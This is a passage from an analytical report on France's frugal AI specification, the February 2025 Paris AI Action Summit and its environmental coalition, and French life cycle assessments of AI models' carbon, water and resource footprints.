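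Berthelot's team could not afford to repeat the training of Stable Diffusion to measure its energy use. But training consists of many steps that each use roughly the same amount of energy, so an assessor can measure a few steps and multiply. If ten steps use 1 kilowatt-hour, a run of 500,000 steps uses about 50,000 kilowatt-hours. This method works only if the developer has disclosed how the original model was trained.

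The group also set rules for dividing up the impact of equipment that does several jobs. For networks, the service's share is the data it sends divided by all the data the network carries. For phones and laptops, it is the time spent on the service, multiplied by the fraction of the device that the service occupies, divided by the total time the device is in use. AFNOR gives 0.2 as an example of that fraction and sets it to 1 if nobody has measured it. If someone uses a phone for seven hours a day, including ten minutes on a chatbot, the chatbot's share of the phone's impact is 2.4 per cent by default, but only about 0.5 per cent with a measured fraction of 0.2.

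Many companies build services on a model that somebody else trained. Under the specification, they must count part of the environmental footprint of training, in proportion to their share of all the inferences the model will perform over its lifetime. Only the supplier can estimate that lifetime total, and it has a motive to overestimate it. If it predicts 100 billion inferences and the model performs 10 billion, each client will have counted a tenth of its proper share.

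### Ranked indicators, and no credit for green power

The group sorted the environmental indicators into three levels of priority:

- High: climate change, depletion of minerals and metals, and consumption of primary energy and electricity.
- Medium: water, acidification, fine particles and ionising radiation.
- Low: toxicity to people and to freshwater life.

This order mainly reflects which indicators had public data. The group did not claim that toxicity does less harm than carbon. Some harms can still go unreported, because a provider that wants to call its service frugal has to report only the priority indicators. Water is in the middle tier, even though the group added it because of recent studies of AI's water use. The group separated the water a data centre withdraws from the water it consumes without returning it, a distinction that the CESE's rapporteurs blurred three months later.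 Ionising radiation, on which nuclear power compares badly with other sources, is also in the middle tier. France generates most of its electricity from nuclear power, so French services look better on the indicators that providers must publish than they would on the full list.

Electricity accounting matters more for companies' public claims. Under the market-based method, a firm that runs servers in Poland can buy certificates from a Norwegian hydroelectric plant and report almost no emissions from electricity. AFNOR prefers the location-based method, in which the firm counts the average emissions of the grid where its servers run (p. 29). To claim a positive balance, a provider must use the location-based method and may not count carbon offsets, purchases of renewable or low-carbon power, or the reuse of waste heat (p. 49).

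A sound argument for this rule is that buying a certificate often changes who may claim the clean power without changing how much of it exists. But the rule also gives no credit to a company that has cut emissions by signing a long contract that gets a new wind farm built. The rule suits France, which has a low-carbon grid, because a company can improve its location-based figure just by moving its servers there.

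The group asked for much less on indirect effects, such as rebound. The assessor has to choose a credible alternative without the service. For a driving-assistance system, that means an average new car, which probably has some assistance already, rather than a car from the 1980s. The assessor then lists the likely effects. For automated vehicles, the group's own example, these include longer journeys because travel is cheaper and less tiring, earlier replacement of cars as the software improves, and more urban sprawl. The provider must state whether it has planned a countermeasure for each effect, and offsets do not count. It does not have to quantify any of this. A provider could list a rebound effect large enough to cancel its savings, plan nothing against it, and still meet the rules for publishing a claim of frugality.

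### Thirty-one practices and a vote

The 31 good practices came mostly from interviews and accounts of real projects. Some are routine engineering, such as compressing data or using open datasets for prototypes. Others change how an organisation makes decisions. The project guidance includes a suggested carbon budget under which a team that launches a new application must shut down an existing one of comparable impact.

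Practice number 2, choosing a solution after considering alternatives to AI, is the closest to the idea of frugality. A team should describe its need without naming a solution and justify any target for accuracy or speed. If it accepts that the software will make mistakes and that staff will check the results, it should explain why those checks alone would not be enough. Suppose a town hall wants software that sorts residents' letters with 95 per cent accuracy, and clerks will catch the mistakes. The team has to ask whether 85 per cent would do, whether the letters could wait overnight for a smaller machine, and whether a form with a drop-down menu would make sorting unnecessary. Even after doing all this, a team may call its choice only "a priori" frugal unless it can prove that no more frugal solution exists.

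The group had no measurements of how much each practice saves, so it held a vote, with one vote per person. Contributors rated the practices they knew as low, moderate or high for the gain in frugality and for the effort required, and could also name five favourites. A panel of experts decided the final list. More than half of the voters came from companies, including AI suppliers.

| Rank | Largest gain | Easiest to carry out |
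|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build frugality into every AI project | Reuse trained algorithms and share new ones |
| 2 | Raise awareness and train those involved | Set criteria that justify retraining |
| 3 | Choose a solution after considering alternatives to AI | Compress data |
| 4 | Make better use of existing equipment | Estimate consumption on a small part of the data |
| 5 | Analyse needs | Use open datasets for prototypes |

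No practice appears in both columns. Of the five easiest practices, only reusing trained models came in the top ten for gain, and three (compressing data, estimating consumption and using open datasets) came in the bottom third. The voters therefore expected the largest savings from decisions about needs, training and management, and the smallest from several of the technical steps that an engineer can take alone. A company that starts with the easy practices will mostly become more efficient.

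These rankings are informed opinion. AFNOR acknowledges that they lack indicators and measurements, that the mix of participants may have biased them, and that few of the practices came from published research (p. 38). It also acknowledges that the exercise did not account for rebound effects. This is a serious gap because the practices most exposed to rebound are those that make AI cheaper to run, including the reuse of trained models. A shared model saves a training run, but it also lets many organisations deploy AI that they could not have afforded to build.

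Obtaining data from suppliers is a further difficulty, which the group called the first challenge (p. 36). The method requires figures for proprietary models, cloud infrastructure and processor manufacturing, which the companies that hold them had mostly kept private. Under the method, an assessor who lacks data should use the best available estimate and declare the uncertainty. This is reasonable for a small model on a company's own server, but the result for a service built on a commercial chatbot may be almost entirely an estimate.

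A provider that wants to call its service frugal must publish the life cycle figures, the practices it has adopted with their sources, and a list of possible negative effects. It must state whether an outsider reviewed the assessment but doesn't have to commission a review. There is no maximum footprint and no certificate. The definition of a frugal service begins with a comparison with solutions that don't use AI, but the list of required information has no separate item for it. A provider could mention the comparison under its good practices or leave it out.

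### Who has used it

The best-known user is Mistral AI, which writes in a note to *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* that its 2025 study of its own footprint followed AFNOR's frugal AI methodology. This was a success for Ecolab, because a developer of large commercial models had produced the kind of data the working group lacked. But Mistral used the method to measure a model it had already decided to build and sell.

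In July 2026, French researchers applied the method to Lucie 7B, an open-source language model trained on the public supercomputer Jean Zay. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers the stages from data acquisition to validation, including manufacturing the machines. The team had no data on real use, so it left inference for a later version and estimated only b in the yearly formula, not a or x. It had not obtained the full critical review that ISO rules for life cycle assessment require. The team also noted that others can reuse and modify an open model, so no single assessment can cover all its uses.

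Beyond these two cases, there is little evidence that the specification is being used. DataLab Groupe (2026), the data laboratory of the bank Crédit Agricole, lists it among its useful resources, next to a carbon-tracking tool. Ecolab, on its web page *Digital ecological footprint*, asks people who use the framework to write in with their experience, but doesn't say how many users there are. None of these examples documents an organisation that compared AI with a simpler solution and then decided against AI. Such decisions may well have gone unreported, since a company has little reason to publish a report about software it didn't build. Still, the public evidence shows people using the specification to measure AI's footprint, and hardly ever to reject AI.

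Ecolab seems to have recognised that the specification's hundred pages were too many for most organisations. In June 2025, with AFNOR and the industry association Hub France IA, it published a nine-page list of 15 voluntary commitments and invited comments. The introduction to Ecolab's *Engagement Kit for Frugal Artificial Intelligence Within Your Organisation* (2025) puts questioning the need for AI "above all". Only one commitment deals directly with need, and under it the organisation defines its need precisely and does not exceed it. Most of the others concern efficient models, data management, measurement and reporting. The commitment on staff training even includes making businesses aware of the opportunities of AI. The kit is more practical than the specification and names a person responsible for each commitment, but it focuses somewhat more on efficiency and less on frugality.

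### European and international successors

The working group also hoped to shape later standards, and that has gone better. On 10 June 2024, the same month as the French publication, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved preliminary work on the environmental impact of AI. The resulting draft, prEN 18287, includes a framework, a calculation method, reporting guidelines and good practices, according to StandICT.eu's *Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation of artificial intelligence systems*. SPEC 2314 has the same four parts. DIN, the German standards body, lists a German and English version of the draft dated November 2026 in its *Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation of artificial intelligence systems* (2026). In December 2026, two and a half years after the French text, the European standard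 was still a draft.

The working title has changed from "guidelines and metrics" to "requirements and guidance", which suggests a firmer document. DIN's abstract covers evaluation, reduction, reporting and indirect consequences. It does not contain the word "frugal" or address whether a task needs AI. If the final text keeps to that outline, it will reflect France's method of measurement more than its idea of sufficiency.

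Other bodies finished sooner, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, which issued recommendation L.1801 in February 2026. Its *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026) is based on life cycle assessment and the same two earlier ITU texts as the French method. ITU lists Arcep, Orange, Nokia and several Chinese companies among the recommendation's supporters. By April, ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, had a matching text at the final draft stage. Spain went further than France in one respect by producing a standard that companies can certify against, UNE 0086:2025. Paz-Ruza and colleagues praise the Spanish standard's clear boundaries and reporting rules but criticise its focus on carbon from large language models. They class SPEC 2314 with the high-level texts that help organisations govern AI but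 leave users to design the measurements.

The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, took a different approach with its specification, Software Carbon Intensity for AI, which measures carbon emissions as a rate. The group presents it as a way to make the footprint of AI systems transparent and comparable. A rate is simple to compare, but in the invented example above the rate would fall from 6 grams to 2.4 while total emissions quadrupled. Growth in use can therefore show up as a problem in a yearly total but not in a rate. None of these texts had won general acceptance by August 2026, when *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) counted more than a dozen groups claiming to develop standards for AI emissions and found no standard in wide use.

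To keep these efforts from contradicting one another, the French environment ministry brought together experts from the standards bodies ISO, ITU and IEEE at UNESCO in Paris in October 2024. Fropier and several other members of the SPEC 2314 group took part. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), the second version of the experts' joint plan, recommends reporting yearly totals as well as impact per unit of work. The experts also kept the central idea of frugality by calling it a best practice to compare AI with alternatives that do less environmental harm. But they were short of data and of people who understood both AI and environmental assessment, and they suggested that assessors might begin with greenhouse gases alone and add water and materials later. That would be easier, but it would temporarily set aside the reason the French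 had wanted several indicators.

The experts also asked for guidance on trade-offs between energy consumption and testing for robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working properly in unexpected conditions. Tests for dangerous capabilities use computing power too, because evaluators have to run a model many times to find out what it can do. A strict resource budget could therefore reduce safety testing as well as waste. The experts did not rank energy above testing, and SPEC 2314 contains no instruction to reduce safety testing.

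*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* explains that energy consumption is one factor that can help place a general-purpose model in the EU AI Act's "systemic risk" category, which brings further obligations for its provider. A developer that measures a training run's energy use to assess its footprint therefore also produces data that regulators can use to decide which models need closer oversight.

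## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025, eight months after AFNOR published its specification, France and India co-chaired a summit in Paris, the third in the series that Britain had begun at Bletchley. Britain had called its meeting a safety summit, but the French organisers called theirs an "action" summit. Its three aims were wider access to safe and independent AI, more frugal AI, and effective global governance.

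### Where safety and the environment sat in the programme

President Macron made Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the French AI commission, his special envoy for the summit. Five other envoys each ran a track with its own working group. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* divides the subjects between them like this:

| Track | Envoy | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
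| Innovation and Culture | Roxanne Varza | Productivity, infrastructure, copyright, reliable news, AI's environmental footprint |
| Trusted AI | Guillaume Poupard | Safety and security, cyberattacks, malicious use, disinformation, discrimination |
| Public Interest AI | Martin Tisné | Shared data, open models, access for poorer countries |
| Future of Work | Sana de Courcelles | Jobs, training, working conditions |
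| Global Governance of AI | Henri Verdier | Coordination between existing international bodies |

Neither kind of risk had its own track. Frugal AI was one of the summit's three aims, yet Varza, who directs the Paris start-up campus Station F, had to handle it alongside copyright and competitiveness. The team working on it consulted more than 150 organisations in 20 countries.

Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency, led the safety track. His group included more than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and some 30 companies. It promised to work on serious risks from malicious use and to review the voluntary safety commitments made by leading AI companies. The organisers also planned a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would rehearse a cyber crisis. The track's description does not include loss of control, a risk France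 had acknowledged at Bletchley and Seoul.

The main events took place in the Grand Palais, with a forum on 10 February largely about what AI could do and a leaders' session the next day. While the leaders met, the ecology ministry held a Forum for Sustainable AI in its own building. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the ecology ministry's forum as one of more than 100 side events. Another side event covered the scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

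The environmental bodies did reach a larger public before the summit. On 7 February, nine public and academic institutions, including ADEME, Arcep, the CESE and the national computing research institute Inria, staged a mock trial at the Sorbonne for 500 to 600 people. According to the event's booklet, Usbek & Rica's *Y a-t-il une IA pour sauver la planète ?* (2025), a journalist acting as prosecutor argued that no AI would save the planet, and a comedian argued that one could.

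### Why the organisers widened the agenda

The organisers argued mainly that many countries had been left out of international work on AI. By the French Presidency's count, only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. A government with no frontier AI company has little to negotiate at a meeting about frontier models, but it may care a great deal about access to computing power, or about models that work in its own languages. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, similarly told deputies a month after the summit that France had invited countries from all over the world because a technology this powerful could not be left to a few large companies (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025).

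In the introduction to the press kit, Bouverot, the summit envoy, wrote of demystifying AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality" and promised a week of demonstrations. This continued the "dedemonizing" approach of the commission's report.

The summit also had an openly economic motive. In his speech closing the first day, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron announced €109 billion of private investment and urged the audience to choose France and Europe for AI, adding that "this is exactly what this summit is about".

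The environmental reason for widening the agenda rested on a forecast that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. The organisers called this trajectory untenable and hoped to bring the digital and environmental transitions together internationally. France's other reasons would have been enough without this one, since it also wanted to attract investors, involve more countries and make the technology seem less frightening.

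The environmental aim also conflicted with the economic one. A few pages before the warning about energy, the press kit advertises French electricity to data-centre companies as abundant, competitively priced and low in carbon. Macron made the same pitch in his speech at the Grand Palais, saying that an American friend said "drill, baby, drill", but in France it was "plug, baby, plug". He did not call for using AI sparingly or mention catastrophic risk in the speech.

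### What the leaders agreed

The leaders' text from the AI Action Summit, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civilian uses of AI. "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet" is the fifth of its six priorities, after access, trustworthiness, innovation and work, and before international cooperation.

The detail on sustainability is in a single bullet point about energy. The signatories write that they discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". The Seoul ministers had already mentioned AI's energy use, so the new part was a discussion devoted to the subject. The signatories list its results as shared knowledge to encourage investment in sustainable systems, further international discussion, a showcase of energy-friendly innovation, and an observatory on AI's energy impact at the International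 Energy Agency (IEA).

Nobody promised to consume less or to publish any figures. The declaration does not mention water, minerals or carbon emissions. It does not mention frugality either, although this was the second of the summit's aims. What it calls "energy-friendly" innovation is efficiency in AFNOR's terms. French officials put sustainability into the declaration's title but did not include their own idea of sufficiency in the text.

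One three-sentence paragraph covers safety. The signatories write that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. They then promise to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, with disinformation the only specific danger in the paragraph.

This was a clear step back from Seoul, where ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the French summit. The Paris text contains no thresholds and no plan for agreeing on any. Poupard's track was supposed to include work on malicious use, but the leaders did not mention it.

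The most concrete commitment was a platform for AI in the public interest, which concerned neither risk. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, founded the platform, and it became an organisation called Current AI. According to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, it started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies such as Google and Salesforce. Chappaz told deputies the figure was €400 million. The leaders also backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs. Chappaz told the deputies that the joint declaration was meant to regulate the use of algorithms in sensitive areas, but no passage in it does so.

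### Who signed, and why two governments refused

Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's list (2025). Other totals differ slightly, partly because of clerical errors. One version includes Estonia twice, leaves out Cambodia and adds organisations such as Inria and the AI company Hugging Face.

France won the support of more than twice as many countries as Britain had at Bletchley, including China and India. According to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Paris. The most important countries that did not sign were the United States and the United Kingdom.

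British officials said they agreed with much of the text. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson objects that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so the environment was not its reason for refusing.

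Not everyone believed this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to see what in the declaration the government could disagree with. John Tasioulas, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought Britain was siding with Washington and that it wanted lighter regulation than the EU. Downing Street denied following the Americans. Both accounts could be partly true, since ministers who found the text weak on security would also have had little reason to argue with the Trump administration over it.

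American officials gave no specific reason for not signing. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry and that growth should come before safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that the Americans disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. According to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit*, the disputed wording reportedly also included "sustainable and inclusive AI". If so, the environmental language may have contributed to the American refusal, though it was probably not the main reason.

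In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi alleges that the American delegation demanded the cuts that weakened the statement, then refused to sign because of the passages on diversity. If this one commentator's account is right, safety researchers blamed France for a gap that the United States had helped to create.

### A coalition without obligations

The summit's main environmental outcome was the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France launched on 11 February with the UN Environment Programme and the ITU. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition announced it in *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The founders wanted the environment to have a place in world debate on AI "in much the same way AI security or AI ethics are studied", but did not argue that safety deserved less attention.

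Accounts of the launch disagree about its size. The ministry announced 91 partners, including ten countries and five international organisations. IISD, drawing on a UNEP press release, reported more than 100, including 11 countries. The names in the ministry's French press kit, the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Lancement d'une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025), add up to 92:

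| Category | Partners |
|---|---|
| Companies | 39 |
| Research centres | 11 |
| Associations | 7 |
| Investors | 8 |
| Public bodies | 3 |
| Start-ups and small firms | 8 |
| Countries | 10 |
| International organisations | 6 |
| **Total** | **92** |

The extra one is almost certainly CODES, an older UN-backed coalition on digital sustainability. The French list counts it as a sixth international organisation, but UNEP, the ITU and the UN Development Programme lead it and are already on the list. Without CODES, the total is 91. UNEP's higher figure probably includes organisations that joined later, since they could do so through an online form. For the launch, 91 is the safer figure because readers can check it against the names.

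The companies included Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, as well as IBM, Salesforce, Baidu, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Shift Project, which had campaigned for digital sobriety since 2018, also joined. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic were not on the list. The ten supporting governments included Britain but not India, the summit's co-chair.

Joining the Coalition for Sustainable AI costs nothing, and its founding document describes it as a community outside international law, with no binding commitments. Members and supporters endorse a one-page "shared vision", and the Coalition puts their logos on its website. It also lists members' projects, which other members do not have to endorse.

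In the shared vision, signatories call for standard measurements, life cycle assessment under several criteria, public reporting and research into algorithms that need less computing. They warn that AI's footprint could exceed planetary boundaries and could also limit "the deployment of AI at scale", a limit they want to avoid. Advocates of digital sobriety would ask how much deployment is worth having. The shared vision does not address that question, which helps to explain how Nvidia and The Shift Project could both support it.

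Several of the first projects were ready in time for the summit, including the experts' plan for coordinating standards and the Frugal AI Challenge, which the ministry ran with Hugging Face and the volunteer group Data for Good. More than 60 teams built models to spot climate disinformation, identify areas at risk of fire, or detect illegal logging from sound recordings. The judges scored energy consumption as well as accuracy. This rewarded efficient models, but no team could win by showing that a task didn't need AI, because the organisers had already chosen the tasks.

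### What the Coalition has done since

By spring 2026 the Coalition for Sustainable AI had about 220 members and the support of 23 countries and international organisations. Much of its activity is bringing people together and publicising their work. Its staff have built a members' directory, run webinars and networking breakfasts, and organised or attended sessions at UN climate and ocean conferences. Its online hub listed 41 initiatives that use AI to help the environment and 25 that try to reduce AI's own footprint, so the emphasis had moved some way towards what AI can do for nature. An ocean programme that the French minister announced in June 2025 also uses AI to help the environment.

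Other projects deal with the footprint directly. The standards experts met again in December 2025 and revised their joint plan. The Resilient AI Challenge, which grew out of preparations for the next summit, in India, is a competition to compress trained models so that they use less energy without losing much accuracy. The company Resilio is leading a life cycle assessment of generative AI using up to 16 indicators and hopes to finish it by the 2027 summit in Switzerland. In spring 2026 it had one confirmed corporate partner, the cloud provider Exoscale.

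A guide to buying sustainable AI is due in the second half of 2026 and could matter more than any of these if public buyers apply it. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's news page has no entry for the guide, though it lists a breakfast with Mistral on 20 October.

The same page records that the UN Environment Assembly adopted a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment on 12 December 2025. The Coalition took part in side events at that meeting, but governments negotiated the resolution. The resolution is the best evidence that attention to the subject lasted beyond the Paris summit. There is not yet a published case of a Coalition member cutting its total consumption because it joined.

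### The position paper by Inria and the ministry

The most substantial environmental text of the summit was a position paper, *Les principaux défis à relever pour favoriser la performance environnementale de l'IA* (2025). Inria coordinated it with Ecolab and the ecology ministry's digital department. Thirty-six organisations took part, and nearly a hundred experts attended the consultations. The paper lists staff of Google, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and IBM among its contributors, with the caveat that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

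The contributors set out five challenges:

- developing hardware and software that use fewer resources;
- building smaller, specialised models on reliable data;
- improving methods and data for measuring the footprint;
- making equipment last longer, and reusing and recycling its parts;
- changing the image of AI so that people develop frugal tools and use them sensibly.

The paper's main argument, made in the second and fifth challenges, is about why models grow. Developers want systems that can do everything, and large language models improve sharply once they pass certain sizes. Scientific benchmarks also reward general performance, so a small model that does one job well gets little credit. The contributors want new benchmarks for specialised tasks, and public labels or partnerships to help suppliers advertise frugal models. They add that the cost of very large systems pushes owners towards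 profitable uses and away from the common good.

The paper supports this with charts from fields such as medical imaging and object detection, where larger models do not always perform better. This is good evidence for a hospital that needs software to read one type of scan, but weaker evidence about general assistants, whose users value being able to ask for almost anything. The paper's own chart of language models shows reasoning scores jumping as developers use more computing power for training.

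Safety researchers also worry about these jumps, because a model that suddenly becomes better at reasoning may also become better at something dangerous. A policy of favouring small, specialised models could therefore have served both safety and the environment, at least where the largest models are the most dangerous. The contributors did not make this connection. They acknowledged that AI raises many questions beyond the environment but limited their discussion to environmental ones.

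Two of the paper's numerical claims need care. The paper compares the largest computers, which perform about 10^18 operations per second, with the 10^25 operations needed to train the latest models. The first figure is a speed and the second a total, so the gap looks more alarming than it is. One such machine running at full speed would finish the training in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The paper also states that the energy needed for training had grown 750-fold in two years, which cannot be right for leading models. An Epoch AI study cited in a footnote found that the computing used to train such models grew by a factor of four to five a year, or 16 to 25 over two years, and chips became more efficient over the same period.

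The contributors wanted ambitious collective targets but lacked precise data on AI's footprint, and they ended up with a research programme with no targets for energy, water or emissions. They also considered it unrealistic to do without AI entirely, which few advocates of frugality propose. The harder question of which uses to give up gets much less space than chips, algorithms and recycling.

### The case that Paris neglected safety

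Safety researchers began objecting before the summit opened, when the newsletter Transformer leaked a draft of the statement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The leaders adopted the draft unchanged, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected that by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI systems would be like a new country of highly intelligent people. He argued that international talks had to deal more fully with the use of AI in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and with the dangers of autonomous systems. He asked governments to make companies publish their safety plans and to help outside evaluators test models.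 The first concern listed in his statement, however, was keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, which can also be an argument for building advanced AI faster.

The critics' best evidence was the first full edition of Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report, a 298-page document supported by more than 30 countries, including France, as Wildeford points out. The report assessed what general-purpose AI could do, what risks it carried, among them catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and how developers might reduce them. It did not recommend policies. The leaders had the report in time for the summit but did not mention it in their statement. A summit report published by the ITU's AI for Good programme calls the experts' work "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach, which favoured "tools not rules".

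Researchers who knew climate politics found this especially galling. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that France had presented the meeting as AI's equivalent of a climate COP. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher quoted by Zvi, asked people to imagine the 2015 Paris climate conference as an "Energy Action Summit" that welcomed the fossil fuel industry and ignored the scientists' reports.

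Some of the criticism was overstated. Transformer wrote that Paris had "ignored" the Seoul commitments entirely, but the signatories had at least noted them, and Amodei welcomed the safety plans that more than 16 companies had by then agreed to follow. Transformer also reported that Bouverot dismissed existential risk as "science fiction". In the official press kit, the phrase is about demystifying AI in general and does not mention existential risk, though a reader who knew the French commission's report could reasonably read it as a dismissal.

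The summit's defenders answered that the change of subject was good. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that speculative dangers distract from the urgent problems of existing systems. A commentary on the trade site eTrade for all says the summit's real achievement was to shift the focus from risk, as at Bletchley, to innovation and the public good.

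The first of these defences would be stronger if the leaders had used the space for present harms. But David Leslie, director of ethics and responsible innovation research at the Alan Turing Institute, told Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the text didn't adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Davies gives bias, cybersecurity and privacy as examples of pressing risks. The text disappointed both people who worried about today's AI and people who worried about tomorrow's, so the leaders cannot simply have preferred proven dangers to speculative ones.

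Critics who thought the summit had sidelined safety mostly blamed the promotion of business. Transformer's editors pointed to the promotion of Mistral and other French companies, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a pivot to "boosterism". Transformer mentions the environmental work once, in passing, as "non-binding commitments" to study AI's impact. These critics would have had good reason to name the environment if they thought it had displaced safety.

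### The case that the environmental promises were weak

People concerned about AI's environmental footprint were less critical of the Paris summit, partly because their issue had started with less political attention. Müller and Spielkamp direct AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they write that the debate about making AI itself sustainable had entered international politics and was "there to stay", but they were unimpressed by the summit's billion-dollar promises and Big Tech parties.

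Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique objected to the language. Galissaire told Davies that countries tend to end up with platitudes when so many of them draft a text together, and that words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" are "devoid of any meaning" unless the signatories agree on definitions. France already had an agreed definition of frugal AI in AFNOR's specification, but the leaders did not use it. Galissaire was more hopeful about the energy observatory, which would at least produce data.

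The organisers had also written in the press kit that sustainable AI meant, "in real terms", commitments to use low-carbon energy, research into AI's environmental impact, evaluation of models on that basis, new standards and greener investment. The summit produced research and a plan for standards. The leaders' statement contains no commitment to low-carbon energy, and on investment it offers only shared knowledge. COP21, the CESE's model for such an event, had produced a binding treaty with a temperature goal, whereas the Coalition asked its members only for a signature and a logo.

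Some in the industry objected even to this text. UKAI, a British trade body, told the BBC that it agreed with environmental responsibility but questioned how to balance it with AI's growing need for energy. It cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign. A stricter text on energy might have lost France more signatures, and France, as a host that had just announced €109 billion of investment in AI, was in a poor position to ask for one.

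A year after the Paris summit, AI's computing was still missing from international climate frameworks. *People, Planet, Progress*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, urged governments to use the February 2026 summit in India to agree on ways to include it.

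## Measuring the footprint of AI, 2025 and 2026

Governments need to know how large the footprint of AI's computing is before they can include it in a climate framework. In the year and a half after the Paris summit, four French teams tried to measure it. Mistral assessed its flagship model. Researchers from the national research centre CNRS and two companies assessed Lucie, a small open model. The Green IT association, a group of independent experts, estimated the footprint of all the world's AI servers, and Arcep commissioned tests of the electricity that single requests use. Each team drew the boundaries of its assessment differently, so the four results cannot simply be added together, but they give a reasonable idea of scale.

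### Training one model

In July 2025, Mistral AI published a study of the environmental footprint of Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and with ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed the study. Mistral AI put the footprint at 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about what 2,400 French adults are responsible for in a year, and 281,000 cubic metres of water. It also reported resource depletion equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony, a scarce element that assessors use as a common unit for metals and minerals.

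The scope of the 20,400-tonne figure is unclear. Mistral lists it as the footprint of training, but dates it "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage". Arcep takes this to mean 18 months of training, while The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* describes it as training plus 18 months of operation. Neither reading fits the dates well, since Mistral was founded in April 2023 and released Large 2 in July 2024.

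The study was still more complete than most of what AI companies publish. Mistral included the manufacture of the servers, the electricity for cooling and ordinary processors, and the carbon intensity of the grids it actually used. Meta had counted only the electricity used by the graphics chips for its Llama 3 405B model. But Mistral had to estimate the impact of making those chips, because no reliable inventory existed. It also released its findings only as a news item, so outsiders can't check them, as Arcep points out.

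The Lucie team showed its working. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* sets out a calculation in four steps:

1. Making the relevant part of the Jean Zay supercomputer, with its 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips, storage, power supply and cooling, emitted 2,169 tonnes. The team spread this over the equipment's working life and added refrigerant leaks and diesel, which gave 194 tonnes a year.
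2. That part of the machine uses 10,299 megawatt-hours a year. At 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, the French average for 2024, this adds about 224 tonnes.
3. The total, about 418 tonnes, divided by 11.39 million hours of chip use, gives 36.7 grams per chip-hour.
4. Training Lucie took 574,564 chip-hours, so it emitted 21.1 tonnes.

Manufacturing, the leaks and diesel together made up 46 per cent of the total, and electricity 54 per cent. This supports the argument Ligozat and her colleagues made in 2021 that counting only electricity misses much of the footprint in France. At the world average carbon intensity of 445 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity, the same training run would have emitted about 240 tonnes, and the hardware would have accounted for only 4 per cent of that.

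Manufacturing's share of the footprint also depends on how long the equipment is used. The Lucie team assumed ten years for the computing equipment, six in intensive use and four in lighter work. The Green IT association assumed three years for AI servers worldwide. If Jean Zay's computing equipment were used for only three years, Lucie's footprint would rise to about 30 tonnes, with 62 per cent from manufacturing. Keeping hardware in service longer is therefore one of the most effective ways for a French computing centre to reduce its climate impact.

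The team left out failed runs and early experiments, although AFNOR's method requires developers to count them. The omitted emissions could be large. For BLOOM, an open model trained on the same supercomputer, emissions rise from 50.5 to 124 tonnes when assessors include testing, evaluation and debugging.

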